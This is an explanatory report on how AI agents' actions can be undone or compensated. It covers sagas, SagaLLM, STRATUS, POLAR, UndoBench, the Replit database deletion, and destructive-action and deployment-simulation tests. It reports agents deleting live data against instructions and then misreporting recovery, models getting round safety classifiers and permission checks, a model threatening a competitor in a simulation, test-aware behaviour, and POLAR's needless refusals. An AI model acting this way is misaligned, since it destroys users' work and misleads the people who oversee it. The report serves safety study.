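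Before each change, the database writes the old value to its undo log. If everything goes well, the program commits the transaction, making the changes permanent. If something fails, the program aborts and the database rolls back, reading the log from the newest entry to the oldest and restoring each old value. The order matters when a transaction changes the same value twice. If a stock count went from 12 to 11 and then to 10, the log holds 12 followed by 11. Reading backwards restores 11 and then the original 12, whereas reading forwards would leave the count at 11.

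A transaction can't be rolled back after it commits, because other people can then use the new values. Before the commit, the database normally hides the changes from everyone else, so nobody can have relied on them. After the commit, another customer may buy three kettles and bring the stock down to 8. Restoring the old value of 12 would then make the shop's records count kettles it has already sold.

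An agent can easily commit a change, and so lose the ability to roll it back, without noticing. Waghmare and Sufi updated a SQLite database through an MCP tool that committed each update before returning a result, which left no open transaction for a later rollback command to undo. An agent that planned to try a change and roll it back if it looked wrong would find out too late that the change was permanent.

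Waghmare and Sufi could still reverse the update if they had saved the old value themselves. They sent a second update that restored the old value only if the row still held the agent's value. If someone had changed the row since, the second update left the later value in place.

NaSh, the command line designed by Gyawali and colleagues, would keep a similar log for files. It would write each change to the real disk at once and save the old version of the file in a separate layer. Other programs would see the new version immediately, which they cannot do with staged files. Committing a change in NaSh would therefore only delete the old version, whereas in a database it makes the change visible to others. The user could put off committing until the disk fills up, which would help when people notice an agent's mistake long after it happened.

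### Sagas

No single transaction can cover the shop's database, a card processor and a customer's mailbox, because no single system controls all three. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a chain of small transactions that each commit separately. Every step has a compensating action, prepared in advance, that offsets it. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt the idea to language model agents. If step j of a saga fails, the full sequence of events is:

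T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Each T is a completed step and each C is its compensating action. The compensating actions run in reverse order, as in an undo log, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Suppose the shop's agent handles an order for a £40 kettle in four steps. It reserves a kettle, charges the customer's card, emails the customer to promise delivery on Friday, and books a courier. The first three steps succeed, but no courier will deliver to the address. The agent then works backwards:

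| Completed step | Compensating action | Result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the customer | Send an apology | Partly compensated | The first email, and anything the customer did because of it |
| Charge £40 | Refund £40 | Compensated | A card fee for the shop and a few days' wait for the customer |
| Reserve one kettle | Return one kettle to stock | Stock count correct again | Any sale lost while the kettle was reserved |

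The last compensating action adds one kettle to the stock instead of restoring the old number. If the stock fell from 12 to 11 and other customers then bought three, adding one gives the correct figure of 9. Restoring 12 would ignore those three sales, the same mistake as rolling back after a commit.

If the order in this example had gone through, the agent would have sent one email. Because the order failed, it sent two, and the shop can take back neither. Compensation can therefore raise the count of irreversible actions even as it reduces the harm. The shop could avoid the broken promise by having the agent book the courier before it emails the customer. For this reason, engineers generally place the hardest steps to undo at the end of a saga.

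A saga also gives up some of the protection of a transaction. Other people can see the half-finished order, and a compensating action can itself fail, for instance if the customer has closed the card account. Chang and Geng mention an alternative called two-phase commit, in which every system confirms it is ready before any commits. It gives stronger guarantees, but the systems may get stuck waiting for one another, and a customer's mailbox could not take part.

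### SagaLLM and STRATUS

SagaLLM keeps a saga's records outside the language model, because a model can lose track of earlier steps in a long conversation. For each operation, it stores the inputs, the result, the model's reasoning and the compensating action. It also stores the dependencies between operations, so it can work out what a failure affects.

In Chang and Geng's main example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. They reserve the outbound flight, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and the flight home, in that order. If the flight home is no longer available, SagaLLM cancels the earlier bookings in reverse order and replans the affected part of the trip. The traveller still pays any cancellation fees.

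Chang and Geng gave four language models planning puzzles rather than real bookings, such as getting guests to a wedding on time, and then introduced a disruption. In the wedding puzzle, an accident at 1 p.m. tripled travel times to and from the airport. One model, DeepSeek R1, then sent a driver to the airport shortly after 1 p.m., although in the original plan he had arrived there by 12:40. It had dropped an action that had already happened. SagaLLM avoids this by keeping a permanent log of completed actions. Chang and Geng work through individual cases but report no success rates, so their results illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of how well SagaLLM solves it.

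*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies transactions to agents that repair cloud services. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and try to fix it. A rule called transactional no-regression requires that an attempted fix not leave the system worse than before. According to Kang and colleagues, STRATUS enforces this rule with an undo agent that keeps a stack of the actions taken, and a measure of the fault's severity that determines whether each attempt commits or aborts.

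Suppose the shop's website is slow. The repair agent raises a memory limit and then sends half the visitors to a second server, but errors increase. The undo agent takes the latest action off the stack first, so it sends the visitors back to the original server and then restores the old memory limit. The repair agent can then try something else. The rule protects the state of the system, but it doesn't help customers who saw an error page during the failed attempt.

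Chen et al. report in the conference version that STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier repair agents on two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Being able to undo a bad fix apparently makes an agent more useful as well as safer, because it can experiment with less risk. These results come from test systems, and *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, notes that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

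### Checking for a way back before acting

Most outside services do not tell an agent whether it can undo a call, or for how long. Gyawali and colleagues propose that each service include in its response an "undo context" that contains any time limit and the information needed to start the undo. If one service calls others, it passes on the earliest deadline. Suppose the shop's agent books a delivery through a website that uses a courier and a payment company. If the agent has 24 hours to cancel the courier but only two to cancel the payment, the website would return a two-hour deadline.

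Undo contexts would also help with counting, because a log could class the booking as restorable or compensable at first and change the class automatically when the deadline passed. At the moment, somebody has to look up each company's cancellation rules. But the proposal is only a design, and it depends on service providers writing an undo routine for every call. Gyawali and colleagues accept that some calls may have none.

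Before an agent changes something, such as a passenger's flight, Kang and colleagues' POLAR searches its hand-written rules for a series of calls that would reverse the change, working backwards from the latest step. If it finds no complete series, or one that scores below 0.80 on its scale from 0 to 1, it blocks the agent's call. POLAR does not test the reversal, so finding one does not prove that it would work.

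Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and business, and scored how well the agents completed their tasks. POLAR raised the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two, which had scored highest without POLAR, dropped by 0.07 and 0.12. A simpler method, adapted from SagaLLM's list of compensating actions, beat agents using neither method in 7 of the 18 combinations.

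It is doubtful that the search itself caused the improvement. Kang and colleagues also tested a version on the airline tasks with most of the rules removed. Without them, it could not find a way to undo any change, so it refused nearly everything. This version raised one model's score by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080 in the same set of tests. In the simulated shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the refusals prevented.

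### Going back only as far as necessary

People also need to undo an agent's work when they change their minds partway through a task. *Revisable by Design* deals with this situation. Restarting the task would throw away work that still fits the new request.

The paper proposes a rule called earliest-conflict rollback. The agent looks through its past actions for the first compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new request. If that action is step i, the agent returns to step i − 1, reverses or compensates every step after that point where it can, and makes a new plan from there.

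Going back less far than the rule requires would leave the conflicting action in place, while going back further would discard more good work and might mean compensating more actions. The rule therefore minimizes the total of compensation and wasted work, provided that going back further never reduces either. Rollback can't remove the effects of an irreversible action. If the agent has already emailed customers about an indoor dinner and the user now wants an outdoor barbecue, every possible plan has to account for that email.

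In the paper, Zhai, Li and Wang tested the rule in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. The agent planned events, arranged travel or published reports using simulated tools, and the user's change always conflicted with something the agent had already done. Another language model rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the change | Quality | Steps wasted | Reversing or compensating calls | Tokens used |
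|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 110,000 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 116,600 |
| Know the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 77,100 |

A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as earliest-conflict rollback, and the difference in quality was small enough to be due to chance. However, rollback used about 17% more tokens. Its main advantage outside a simulation would be that it makes fewer compensating calls. If each call were a correction sent to a customer, a full restart would send more than four times as many.

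The test probably favours the rule, because each change contradicted the agent's first compensable action and came soon enough that little later work was lost. If a user changed their mind twenty steps after the conflicting action, the rule would discard all twenty. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a conflict, which a language model judges for each action.

### When undo destroys later work

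Rollback is riskier when other people are using the same system. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a text file that an agent edited and a colleague sometimes edited afterwards. They then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole old file | Restore it only if nobody has changed it since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
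| Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person to decide | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| Colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person to decide | Left for a person to decide |

A three-way merge compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version to work out who changed what. Each result in the table occurred in all four cases, which were the same test with different characters and line endings. They therefore show that the results are repeatable, but not how often colleagues lose work in real offices.

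The most obvious way to use a backup is to restore the whole file, but this also erases any correct changes made since the backup. The restored file matched the original, but the colleague's paragraph was gone. Similarly, if the shop's agent puts a wrong price in the price list on Monday and the owner restores Sunday's copy on Thursday, the shop also loses every correct price that staff entered in between.

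Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem in Git, which many programmers use to save versions of their code. Git can undo the latest saved version, called a commit, with a "soft reset", which keeps the files as they are. This worked for an ordinary commit but failed in both tests where the commit completed a merge of two lines of work. The files came back correctly, but Git's record that a merge was in progress did not. A programmer who then saved the files again could record them as ordinary changes, with no link to the other line of work.

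The undo could also remove the wrong commit. In another pair of tests, a colleague made a commit after the agent did. The command to go back one version then removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so somebody could repair the damage. A simple check prevented this error by blocking the undo unless the agent's commit was still the latest.

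In the researchers' database test, deleting an agent's table also erased a row that someone had added later. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a program that judged the undo by comparing the two states would report success and miss the loss. A good test of an undo must therefore check that the mistake is gone and that other people's later work is still there.

An action counted as restorable can therefore become compensable or worse without any backup expiring. The shop still has Sunday's price list on Thursday, but each correct change that staff make to the live list makes it harder to remove the agent's mistake without losing their work.

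### Paying twice

Rollback can also make an agent repeat an effect that the rollback can't undo. Many systems save checkpoints of an agent, including its conversation so far, so that it can resume after a crash. Suppose the shop's agent saves a checkpoint, pays a supplier £500 for 20 kettles and then crashes. Restoring the checkpoint erases the agent's record of the payment but doesn't reverse the payment itself, so the agent sees an unpaid order and pays again.

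Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what an agent may retry after a restore. Such a record has to be stored outside the checkpoint, or restoring the checkpoint would erase it.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related mistake in *UndoBench*. In their main test, a service carried out an agent's request but the confirmation got lost, so the agent had to work out whether to try again. They ran 12 simulated tasks, including renewing a subscription and making a wire transfer, each with and without the fault.

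When two small open models simply retried after an error, they produced a duplicate effect in 53% of trials. More capable models did not solve the problem, with duplicates in 66% of trials for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. All four models could usually complete the tasks when nothing went wrong, so a test without faults would have missed this weakness.

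A standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent's software attaches to each request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service recognises the repeat and does not carry it out. This works only if the service checks the labels. Only 3 of the 12 simulated services did, and on those three the keys prevented every duplicate. Sah and colleagues then added the check to all 12 services and retested Gemini and GLM. Among tasks that the agents could complete when there was no fault, the share they completed correctly despite the lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates.

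The same keys could protect an agent restored from a checkpoint, but Sah and colleagues did not test that. They left checkpoint restoration out of their main comparison, partly because nobody can take a snapshot of an outside payment service. Their software builds each key from the task, the tool and the details of the request, so a restored agent that made an identical payment would produce the same key. But a language model may not repeat itself exactly. If it ordered a different number of kettles the second time, the key would be different and the payment would go through. If a customer is owed two separate refunds of £40 within one task, the service could also mistakenly refuse the second as a repeat.

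Restoring a checkpoint can also erase useful lessons. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores the agent and its surroundings to an earlier point but keeps notes on how the environment works, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. This raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on tests with long tasks, because the agent was less likely to repeat a mistake.

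Yu and colleagues treat progress from an abandoned attempt as history that may no longer hold, which is right when the surroundings have returned to their earlier state. But for the shop's £500 payment, the notes would need to record that the attempt is over and the supplier still has the money.

### The Replit database

In the best-known case of an agent deleting live data, the main question was whether the owner could recover it. Jason Lemkin, a software investor and adviser, had declared a code freeze and told his Replit agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, SFist (2025) reports. In July 2025 the agent nevertheless ran commands that deleted a live company database with thousands of entries, according to Tom's Hardware.

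When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had acted without permission and had "panicked", and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". These lines, widely quoted in newspapers, are poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model can write a plausible confession without reliable access to the causes of its own behaviour.

On 18 July, Lemkin wrote in posts quoted by LatestLY that the agent had told him Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. The agent had also said that it had destroyed every version of the database. When the rollback worked, Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known its recovery options, according to Fortune (2025).

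The correct answer may have been easy to find. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback as including "any database changes", but the description refers to the user's development environment, which might have left some doubt about a live database. Some news coverage also got it wrong. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* says that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, although it also reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups.

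Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. Fortune reports that he also said Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation and the planning mode make such a deletion less likely. Only the better rollback helps after a deletion, and it would not have helped Lemkin if he had believed the agent and never tried to roll back.

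A recovery route should therefore count only if someone responsible for the agent knows about it and has tested it, even if the agent says the action can be undone or a backup exists. If the shop's nightly backup has been saving empty files since March, a log that classes deletions as restorable will be wrong about all of them, and nobody will know until the shop needs a file back. The shop could restore a few files to a spare computer every month and note the date of the last success beside each backup in the log. The test should also include a file that somebody has changed since the backup, because a plain restore can erase those changes.

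## What do tool lists and staged tests show before release?

Before releasing an agent, a developer can check which of its tools have effects that are hard to undo, or run it on staged tasks and record what it does. A tool list can rule out some irreversible actions, but it can't show how often an agent will take the others. Staged tasks show how an agent behaves, but only in situations that somebody designed.

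### The reversibility ratio

*Revisable by Design* proposes a measure that doesn't require running the agent at all. The reversibility ratio, ρ, is the fraction of the tools available for a task that are idempotent or reversible:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all available tools

In this scheme, a tool is idempotent if it changes nothing outside the agent. The shop's agent has four tools for the kettle complaint. Reading an order is idempotent and saving a draft is reversible, but issuing the refund and sending the email are neither. The ratio of idempotent or reversible tools to all tools is therefore 2/4, or 0.5. If the owner removed the email tool and had staff send the drafts, the ratio would rise to 2/3.

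The remaining tools, a fraction 1 − ρ of the list, are the costly tools, meaning those that are compensable or irreversible. This fraction is not an estimate of the irreversible share, because a tool counts as costly even if all its mistakes can be compensated for with a small fee.

In the registry that Waghmare and Sufi built, 364 of the 536 tools are in the no-effect or restorable class, so an agent with all 536 would have a ratio of about 0.68.

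### Ten tools, two hundred calls

*Revisable by Design* uses the ratio to predict how hard it will be for an agent to adapt when a user changes their mind. According to a corollary in the paper, a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least this many actions with an unavoidable cost:

(1 − ρ) × n

The corollary treats the share of tools as the share of calls, but agents don't use all their tools equally often. It therefore doesn't give a developer a way to estimate a minimum number of costly actions from the tool list alone.

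Suppose the agent that maintains the shop's website has ten tools. Six are idempotent or reversible. They read files, search them, edit a saved copy of the code, run tests, look up orders and save drafts. The other four send emails, pay refunds, order stock and publish the website. The ratio of idempotent or reversible tools to all tools is 0.6, so the corollary predicts at least 80 irreversible actions in 200 calls.

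The agent has the same ten tools on Monday and Tuesday, four of which take irreversible actions. On Monday it repairs the checkout page, calling the editing tool 191 times and each of the other tools once, so it takes four irreversible actions. On Tuesday it tells customers about a late delivery, calling the email tool 191 times and each of the others once, so it takes 194.

The expected number of costly actions is n multiplied by the share of calls that go to costly tools. If the agent used all ten tools equally often, that share would be 0.4 and the corollary would correctly give 80. Its figure is also a valid minimum whenever costly tools get at least 40% of the calls. Coding agents tend to give them a smaller share, with many reads and edits for each message or release.

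The corollary has a second problem, even when an agent uses its tools equally. It counts every costly action, but the paper says elsewhere that a compensable action has to be compensated only if it conflicts with the user's new request. If the agent has emailed customers about a delivery and the owner then asks for a different colour on the website, nobody needs to correct the emails.

The corollary may have held better in the paper's own experiments than it would in most real work. Zhai, Li and Wang built tasks of 12 to 15 steps and switched costly tools on or off to produce ratios of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. An agent has little opportunity to call one tool hundreds of times in such a short task.

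### What a tool list can rule out

The ratio also depends on how a developer packages the tools. If the website agent's six safe tools became one tool with six options, the ratio would drop from 0.6 to 0.2, although the agent could do the same things. If a developer classified tools by the worst action they allowed, an agent whose only tool runs terminal commands would have a ratio of 0, even if it only ever ran tests. This problem is growing because much of the recent growth in downloads that Stein found came from general-purpose tools for operating a browser or computer.

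A tool list doesn't show differences between models either. If the shop replaces its agent's model with a newer one that sends twice as many emails, the ratio stays the same. The company that develops the model also doesn't know which tools its customers will connect.

A tool list is more useful for showing what an agent can't do. If every tool is correctly classified as idempotent or reversible where the shop uses it, the irreversible share will be zero whichever model runs the agent. Classification mistakes are possible, though. A calendar tool may look reversible because the agent can delete an event, but an invitation can carry a message to an outsider.

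A developer could improve the forecast by weighting each tool according to how often an earlier model called it. This requires usage records. A new model may also choose its tools differently, so the developer eventually has to run it.

### A share from recorded test runs

Researchers already have many recordings of agents performing staged tasks. Waghmare and Sufi tested their approval software on 1,209 attack-free runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and tau-squared-bench. The software would have paused 1,904 of the 8,761 calls in those runs, or about 22%. A narrower rule, meant to pause only high-severity calls, would have paused 1,087, or about 12%. Waghmare and Sufi don't say which calls count as high severity.

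The share varies widely with the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Runs | Calls | Calls needing approval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in Slack, a workplace chat service | 21 | 116 | 47 | 41% |
| Banking | 16 | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Office work | 40 | 101 | 24 | 24% |
| Telecoms customer service | 456 | 3,121 | 711 | 23% |
| Shop customer service | 456 | 3,591 | 776 | 22% |
| Airline customer service | 200 | 1,678 | 332 | 20% |
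| Travel planning | 20 | 127 | 6 | 5% |

The overall 22% is close to the customer service figures because customer service accounts for 96% of the calls. A benchmark with only travel planning tasks would have given 5%, presumably because planning a trip mostly involves looking things up.

These percentages include more than irreversible actions. The software also asks for approval for compensable and hard-to-recover actions, so a refund that the shop could reclaim counts as much as a leaked address. Adjusting for this with the registry would mean assuming that agents use all tools equally, the same mistaken assumption behind the corollary. Two-thirds of the registry's tools in those three classes are irreversible, so the adjustment would reduce 22% to about 15%. The benchmarks also have their own tools, which Waghmare and Sufi had to classify separately.

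Some of the pauses come from the session rule, which treats visits to web pages as possible leaks. In the Slack tasks, a rule based only on reading and writing would have paused 34 calls instead of 47.

The result also depends on the unit counted. The agent completed its task in 770 of the 1,209 runs, and 651 of those 770 (85%) contained at least one call that needed approval.

The 22% is not directly comparable with the 0.8% that Anthropic estimated from its API traffic. The 0.8% covers only irreversible actions, and nearly half of that traffic was software engineering, which involves long series of reads and edits. Benchmark designers often write tasks that call for a change, such as a new booking, because they need something to check at the end. All the recorded runs also come from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, and the banks and customers were simulated, so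 no real money moved.

A developer could still learn something by giving an old and a new model the same tasks, but the share of irreversible actions alone would be hard to interpret. A model that looks up more records before paying a refund would have a lower share, and one that fails to pay the refund would have a share of zero, which would look like the best result. This matters in practice because the agent failed in 439 of the 1,209 runs. Comparing the number of irreversible actions in successful runs would avoid both problems.

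### Protecting a user's edits

AI companies also run destructive-action tests, which check whether a model deletes or overwrites things it should leave alone. Coding agents need these tests because a harmless-sounding instruction can lead to a dangerous command. OpenAI gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as examples. An agent might carry out the first by deleting every file Git isn't tracking, and the second by discarding any changes the user hasn't saved to Git.

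In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, OpenAI reports that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's own edits. For example, the shop's developer might correct a phone number on the returns page while an agent is rewriting the same page. The agent might then treat the line it didn't write as an error and restore its own version.

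OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to avoid destructive actions such as reverting a user's edits. During reinforcement learning, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the coding model worked. The coding model earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program so that the model would ask the user about conflicting edits before going ahead. To check the training, OpenAI built a new test of how well the model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions.

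A good score on this test is evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence about other kinds of damage. A model that has practised leaving users' edits alone might still delete a backup to free disk space. The test also has little to do with whether a loss is permanent. The agent makes the same mistake whether the developer had saved the corrected phone number in Git, where anyone could restore it, or had no saved copy, in which case the number might be gone.

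### Anthropic's simulated emergencies

Anthropic built a test for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, using tasks that are difficult to finish without side effects. The model takes over partway through each task, under time pressure and unable to ask a person for guidance. It has a tempting but unauthorised way to solve the problem. Another model simulates the results of its tool calls, so no real system is at risk.

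A similar emergency at the shop might be a full disk that has stopped the website while nobody answers the phone. Deleting a colleague's folder would free enough space at once, but an agent that does this fails for taking a destructive action. An agent that gives up after its first command doesn't work also fails, for being ineffective. To pass, the agent must look properly for a safe solution and either try it or, if it establishes that none exists, stop.

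*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports total failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. The system card shows that Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases and was ineffective in another 0.5%, so most of its failures destroyed nothing. The totals alone don't show how much of the improvement since Opus 4.5 came from fewer destructive actions rather than fewer ineffective responses.

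For its second test, Anthropic searched records of real internal Claude Code sessions for moments when a model had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files or killing other people's jobs. The researchers cut each record off just before that action, had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each produce the next step, and used another model to judge whether the step was destructive. Mythos Preview produced a destructive step in about 18% to 25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in about 40% to 48%, depending on which model's sessions the researchers started from.

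Mythos Preview was destructive 0.3% of the time in one test and around 20% in the other. The second test starts from moments when a model had already gone wrong once, which makes another mistake much more likely. Neither percentage measures how often the model destroys things in ordinary work. In the second test, even Opus 4.6 usually did something else when put back in the same kind of situation, so chance plays a large part and a single clean run is weak evidence that a model is safe.

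The rate may also depend on how long the model deliberates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that when Anthropic's researchers strengthened patterns of internal activity associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed, Mythos Preview deliberated less and took more destructive actions. Strengthening patterns associated with frustration or perfectionism had the opposite effect. If the wording of a task also affects how much a model deliberates, two tests of the same danger could give different rates.

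### Unwanted is not the same as irreversible

Destructive-action tests look for actions that the user wouldn't want. A count of irreversible actions includes everything that nobody can undo, whether or not the user wanted it. The two overlap only in part, as four things the shop's agent might do show:

| | The owner wanted it | The owner did not want it |
|---|---|---|
| **Irreversible** | Pays an authorised refund that the shop can no longer get back | Deletes the only copy of a supplier contract |
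| **Restorable** | Updates the price list as asked | Carelessly overwrites a page that the developer has saved in Git |

An agent would fail a destructive-action test for either action in the right-hand column. A count of irreversible actions would include both actions in the top row. Only the deleted contract would both fail the test and be counted. The authorised refund, which passes the test, is typical of agents' routine work.

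Some unwanted irreversible actions destroy nothing, so a test for destruction could miss them. An earlier version of Mythos Preview posted confidential code on a public website against the user's wishes. In a simulated vending-machine business run by the testing company Andon Labs, an earlier version of the model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. The model had been told that only the most profitable agents would be allowed to continue. A real email containing such a threat would delete no data, but it could not be taken back once the competitor had read it.

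The 0.8% failure rate for Mythos Preview matches the 0.8% of API calls that Anthropic classed as irreversible only by coincidence. The failure rate is a percentage of staged emergencies, and more than half of the failures were cases of giving up too early. The API figure is a percentage of tool calls in customers' traffic, where even an approved email counts as irreversible.

A large drop in an agent's failure rate on a staged test might barely change its count of irreversible actions. Suppose the shop's agent sends 1,000 emails in reply to complaints, each counted as irreversible, and one in every 1,000 complaints puts it in an emergency like those in Anthropic's test. If it failed in 25% of such emergencies, always by destroying something permanently, it would add an average of 0.25 irreversible actions to the 1,000 emails. Cutting that rate to 0.3% would be well worth doing, but the total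 would still be about 1,000.

The count could rise as models improve, because people give more work to a model they trust. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview had a lower rate of reckless tool use than earlier models, yet the company's staff saw more incidents. Anthropic attributes the increase partly to the wider range of work staff gave the model and, to a lesser extent, to somewhat worse behaviour in early versions.

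### Newer models and tests they recognise

The problem persists in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of crossing a line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. During internal use, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in rare cases, and very rarely started other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

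The 0.8% from April does not apply to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so tests of one are informative about the other. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a section of Fable 5.2's system card on a different danger, the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries, from which programmers install software. Such an action can be irreversible because the publisher may be able to withdraw a package from the registry, but not from the computers of people who have already installed it.

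Staged tests are also harder to interpret when a model can distinguish them from real use. External testers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to tell records of real use from test runs that imitated them, and it was right 78% of the time. During the tests, it mentioned that it might be in a test in at most 12% of cases, so a developer who looked only for such remarks could underestimate how often the model suspected a test.

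For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internals instead of relying on what it wrote. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the records from its automated behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The system card, cheema complains, gives little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

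A model that suspects a test may behave more carefully, which would make the rate of destructive actions look too low, or it may take more risks because it believes that nothing is real, which would make the rate look too high. When Anthropic simulated an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company found concerning. Each time they took a harmful action, they had first stated that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the test does not show what they would have done on a real system.

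## Can a simulated deployment predict the share before release?

A developer can replay real conversations from an older model to see what the new model does with them, instead of inventing test scenarios. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and has used it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The same replays could be used to estimate the share of actions that are irreversible if the developer labelled actions as irreversible instead of misaligned. Collecting enough data would be fairly easy. Imitating an agent's tools realistically is harder, and a replay can't show what people will let the new model do after its release.

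### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps, as described by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep the conversation up to each message and discard everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
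4. Have another model label the replies, using fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, label real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

Suppose a customer asked the shop's chatbot whether a kettle was in stock, and the old model replied that it couldn't check. In the replay, the new model replies that it has checked, although it hasn't. If 200 of 100,000 replayed conversations end with a false claim of this kind, the forecast is 0.2%.

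Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. They excluded business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files and all OpenAI API traffic, so their main results describe ordinary chats rather than the work of agents.

Real conversations also give a model few signs that it is being tested. GPT-5.2, when asked to sort records into real use and tests, labeled 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests.

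### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared their forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", past conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7.

Those 13 cases include only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all 27 comparable cases, the scores were 20 and 16 (74% and 59%). Getting the direction wrong matters less when the change is small, but a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large.

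Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were much worse, as some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
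|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first two forecasts were good. The last was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

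Deployment simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rate of misbehaviour more accurately than assuming it would match GPT-5.2's for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked, but it was no more accurate on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Anyone forecasting the share of irreversible actions should therefore check whether simulation predicts it more accurately than last year's figure does.

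The test was also only partly a forecast. The researchers registered predictions before GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, then revised them in April after improving the simulation. They had not yet looked at the results, so they could not have fitted the revised predictions to them. But a developer deciding whether to release the model would have had only the original predictions.

OpenAI has not always been able to complete the fifth step. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company changed its simulation so much after forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with what happened.

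### A model that plays the tools

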